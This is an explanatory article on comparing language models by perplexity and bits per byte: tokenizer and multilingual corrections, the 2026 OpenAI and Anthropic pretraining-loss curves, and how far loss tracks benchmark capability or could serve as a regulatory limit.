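Model B predicts the text better, even though Model A has the lower perplexity. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of its token probabilities, and it is e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as high under B as under A. B has a higher NLL per token only because each of its tokens covers more text. A third model that treated every byte as a token and had the same total NLL as A would have a perplexity of 1.65, although it would predict the text no better than A.

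Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes this effect:

bits per byte = (NLL per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × 0.693)

Bits per byte is also a compression rate. With an efficient code, A's forecasts would compress the 1,000 bytes to about 90, and B's to about 87. Converting a model's perplexity on a text to bits per byte requires only the text's token and byte counts. If two models share a tokenizer, perplexity and bits per byte always rank them the same way.

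Taylor and McCoy use a related correction in their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. They divide each model's total NLL by the number of tokens that one reference tokenizer produces and exponentiate the result. In the example, B's perplexity on A's token count would be exp(480/250) = 6.8, which is below A's 7.4. Choosing a different reference tokenizer changes the perplexities but not the models' ranking.

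One study tested 18 models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, Qwen's 3.5% more and Gemma's 2.1% more. Correcting the scores for these differences swapped the rankings of four pairs of models.

| Pair | Original perplexity | Corrected perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B / Gemma 3 27B | **4.10** / 4.74 | 4.99 / **4.90** |
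| Qwen 3 30B-A3B / Llama 3.1 8B | **6.26** / 6.40 | 6.68 / **6.40** |
| Qwen 2.5 3B / Llama 4 Scout | **8.42** / 8.84 | 9.09 / **8.81** |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B / Llama 3.2 1B | **9.80** / 10.20 | 10.63 / **10.20** |

The correction raised Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity by 21.6%, the largest change in the benchmark. Percentage changes in perplexity are an awkward way to describe the effect, though, because they can differ between models that use the same number of tokens. All the Qwen models use 3.5% more tokens than the reference, but the correction raised the perplexity of the smallest by 9.8% and that of the largest by 6.7%. Log-perplexity, measured in nats, rose by 3.5% for each of them.

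The correction also helps rule out explanations. Llama 4 Scout did worse than Llama 3.2 3B, even though it uses more than five times as many parameters per token. Their tokenizers produce almost the same number of tokens, so token length can't be the reason.

### What bits per byte doesn't correct

A model's tokens can usually spell the same text in several ways. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% to "forecasting" as one token and 2% to "forecast" followed by "ing". The probability of the word is 32%, but an analyst who scores only the split the tokenizer produces uses 30%, which overstates the NLL by 0.065 nats. Scoring any single tokenization understates the probability of the text, by an amount that can differ between models. In 2021, Cao and Rimell proposed adding up the probabilities of the possible tokenizations, but Taylor and McCoy note that this takes much more computation.

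The amount of earlier text a model can see also affects its score. Evaluators often cut a long text into blocks, and the tokens at the start of each block are hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them. If every block has the same number of tokens, a model with short tokens sees less text. Taylor and McCoy's token counts are exact multiples of 512 for five of their six groups of models, which suggests blocks of 512 tokens. Mixtral's blocks would then hold about 12% less text than Llama 3's. After correction, Mixtral trails Gemma 3 27B by only 0.018 nats per reference token, so a difference in context could decide that comparison.

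Document boundaries raise a similar problem. Evaluators can score the first token of each document or skip it, and they can include the previous document in the context or leave it out. If documents average 1,000 bytes and the first token has a loss of 8 nats, skipping it lowers the score by 0.012 bits per byte, which is 40% of the gap between models A and B. A fair comparison applies the same rule to both models, preferably one that scores the same bytes for each.

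### Different languages

The number of bytes per character varies by language. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter takes two, and most Chinese characters take three. If a Russian translation has as many letters as the English original and the same total NLL, its bits per byte will be about half as high. Dividing by characters instead inflates the score for Chinese, which needs few characters to express a sentence.

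In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) examined whether any such measure allows fair comparisons between languages. They trained small models on United Nations documents in six languages and European Parliament proceedings in 21, so that every model learned from translations of the same material. With the United Nations models, English, Arabic and Chinese had similar NLLs per token, but Chinese was far from the others in bits per character. When the researchers divided each translation's total NLL by the length of its English version, the gap for Chinese shrank and French became the outlier. French had a lower NLL per token than English, but its translations were long, so their totals were high.

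Even a measure that corrected for length would depend on the wording of the translation. The researchers tested this on about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions by human translators. Two were ordinary translations, and two were paraphrases worded as differently from them as possible. If the scores reflected only the shared meaning and how well the models handled each language, the four German versions should all score higher than the English sentence or all score lower. With separate English and German models, this did not hold for 47% of sentences by NLL per token and 50% by bits per character. With a single multilingual model, the figures were 51% and 52%.

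Averaging helped, but only for the original sets of translations. The four German sets had average NLLs of 6.43 to 6.64 nats per token, all below the English average of 6.91. The researchers then regrouped the translations, putting the easiest German version of every sentence in one set and the hardest in another. Those sets averaged 5.89 and 7.23, so German looked easier than English on the first and harder on the second. This is a worst case that wouldn't arise by accident, but it shows that translators' choices can matter more than the difference between the languages.

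Poelman and de Lhoneux consider it fair to compare models that use the same test text and the same tokenizer. If the tokenizers differ, they think the comparison may be fair once the scores are converted to a shared unit such as characters. They are much more doubtful about using these scores to decide which language is harder to model.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves

In late 2026, two leading AI companies each published the loss of a base model, and readers were tempted to compare the two figures. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the later training that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

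In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, OpenAI gave the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, held out of training. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes as measured on Anthropic's code.

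The table gives some of the values listed for the two companies in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic model | Loss on Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
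| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 |

Neither news report gives a unit. Raschka reads OpenAI's figures as nats per token, the usual unit. On that reading, GPT-4 gave the correct next token an average probability of 40% (geometric mean), and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is concerned that the curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer change would not be a concern if the figures were known to be per byte. For Anthropic, Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports only that each company uses its own data and units.

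A difference in units could explain the whole gap between the companies. Suppose OpenAI's figures are in nats per token, its tokens average 3.2 bytes, and Anthropic's are in nats per byte. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would then be 0.238 nats per byte, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2's 0.237. These assumptions are invented, but the two curves are consistent with them. One company's code may also be more repetitive than the other's, and so easier to predict.

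### Which comparisons survive

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out its unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR puts the speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times.

To see how much of this depends on the unknown unit and code, write the published loss as

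L = c · (a + x)

where x is the part of the loss that better models can remove, a is the part that no model can predict, such as random passwords in the code, and c converts to the company's unit. This is a simplification, because one body of code may also reward a given improvement more than another does.

| Quantity | Depends on the unit, c | Depends on the unpredictable part, a |
|---|---|---|
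| Level of the loss | Yes | Yes |
| Fall per year | Yes | No |
| Percentage fall | No | Yes |
| Ratio of two rates of fall in one series | No | No |

Comparing levels between the companies is therefore meaningless, and comparing slopes is doubtful. oaoage reports that slopes can be compared, while Faisal says that only shapes can. Faisal's claim is safer, because changing the unit from nats to bits would make any slope 44% steeper.

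Comparing percentage falls avoids the problem of units. Anthropic's loss fell by 10% in seven months, from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for the unreleased model in November. OpenAI's loss was about 0.9 before the change in trend, and at a decline of 0.156 a year it would also fall by about 10% in seven months. The match may be a coincidence. If unpredictable strings accounted for 0.1 of Anthropic's 0.250, the removable part of its loss would have fallen by 17%. Unpredictable strings could also account for some of the loss on OpenAI's code, in a larger or smaller share.

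The ratio of 7.1 is more reliable, but only if c stays the same throughout the series. The tokenizer change that Mowshowitz describes would change c if OpenAI reported nats per token without a correction. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it probably splits the same text into fewer tokens. If it produced 5% fewer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 with GPT-4's tokenizer. The earlier decline would then have been faster than it looks, and the ratio would be around 4 instead of 7.

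This change happened in 2024, so it can't explain the acceleration. A later switch to shorter tokens could lower the loss without any progress, but it would have to produce about 20% more tokens to turn GPT-4's 0.91 into 0.761. It would also lower the loss only once, but OpenAI's loss kept falling, to 0.732. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out data.

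The ratio also depends on how often a company trains a new base model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, and Mowshowitz points out that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure. Several releases with similar base models flatten the early part of the curve, so the later part looks steeper. If the unit stayed constant, the acceleration in the published losses is real, but it may partly reflect OpenAI's return to improving its base models.

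A similar calculation for Anthropic is less stable. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then roughly twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, until the unreleased November model. But if we stop at Claude Opus 5.5, released in September with a loss of 0.243, the later rate is 0.017 and the acceleration disappears. Two endpoints are too few for a firm estimate, and METR's fit for OpenAI excluded unreleased models, so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI's progress accelerated more than Anthropic's.

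### Equal loss, unequal ability

If the two companies measured loss on the same text and in the same unit, their losses would be comparable, but they would still show only how well the base models predict text. Kaplan's objection concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. This stage can greatly improve a model without changing the base model's loss.

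Anthropic compared losses with its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, where higher is better.

| Model | Loss, on its own company's scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
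| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best scores rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 22 points is about a year and a half of progress. The group's own scores are 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, close to Anthropic's. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan's conclusion, as Faisal reports it, is that a low loss tends to guarantee some minimum of capability but sets no maximum.

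Pachocki favors the measure because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. According to 机器之心, OpenAI sees other advantages too. One number summarizes many abilities, it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that it expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This suggests a link between loss and mathematical ability, but the model's results also depended on its later training, so another model with the same loss may not have the same abilities.

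Anthropic's 2026 figures partly support Pachocki. Between Claude Fable 5 and the unreleased November model, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But the score did not rise in proportion to the fall in loss. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points, while from Fable 5.2 to the November model, the loss fell by 0.012 and the score rose by 6.9 points. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower capability score, 175.8 against 177.4.

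METR found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's data, where capability scores did not speed up as much as the loss did in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss wouldn't capture this skill because it is an average over single next-token predictions.

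If the loss were used as a limit, developers could also make it look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how they end pretraining or by letting the test data differ in format from the training data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that they would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss. He also worries that a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous.

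*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress the loss doesn't measure, using models that anyone can download. Among those trained to reason, capability at a fixed base-model perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best downloadable models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov found a similar result whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of training data. If the result also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers a slowdown that large far from certain, because companies under a cap would have more reason to improve their models in other ways.
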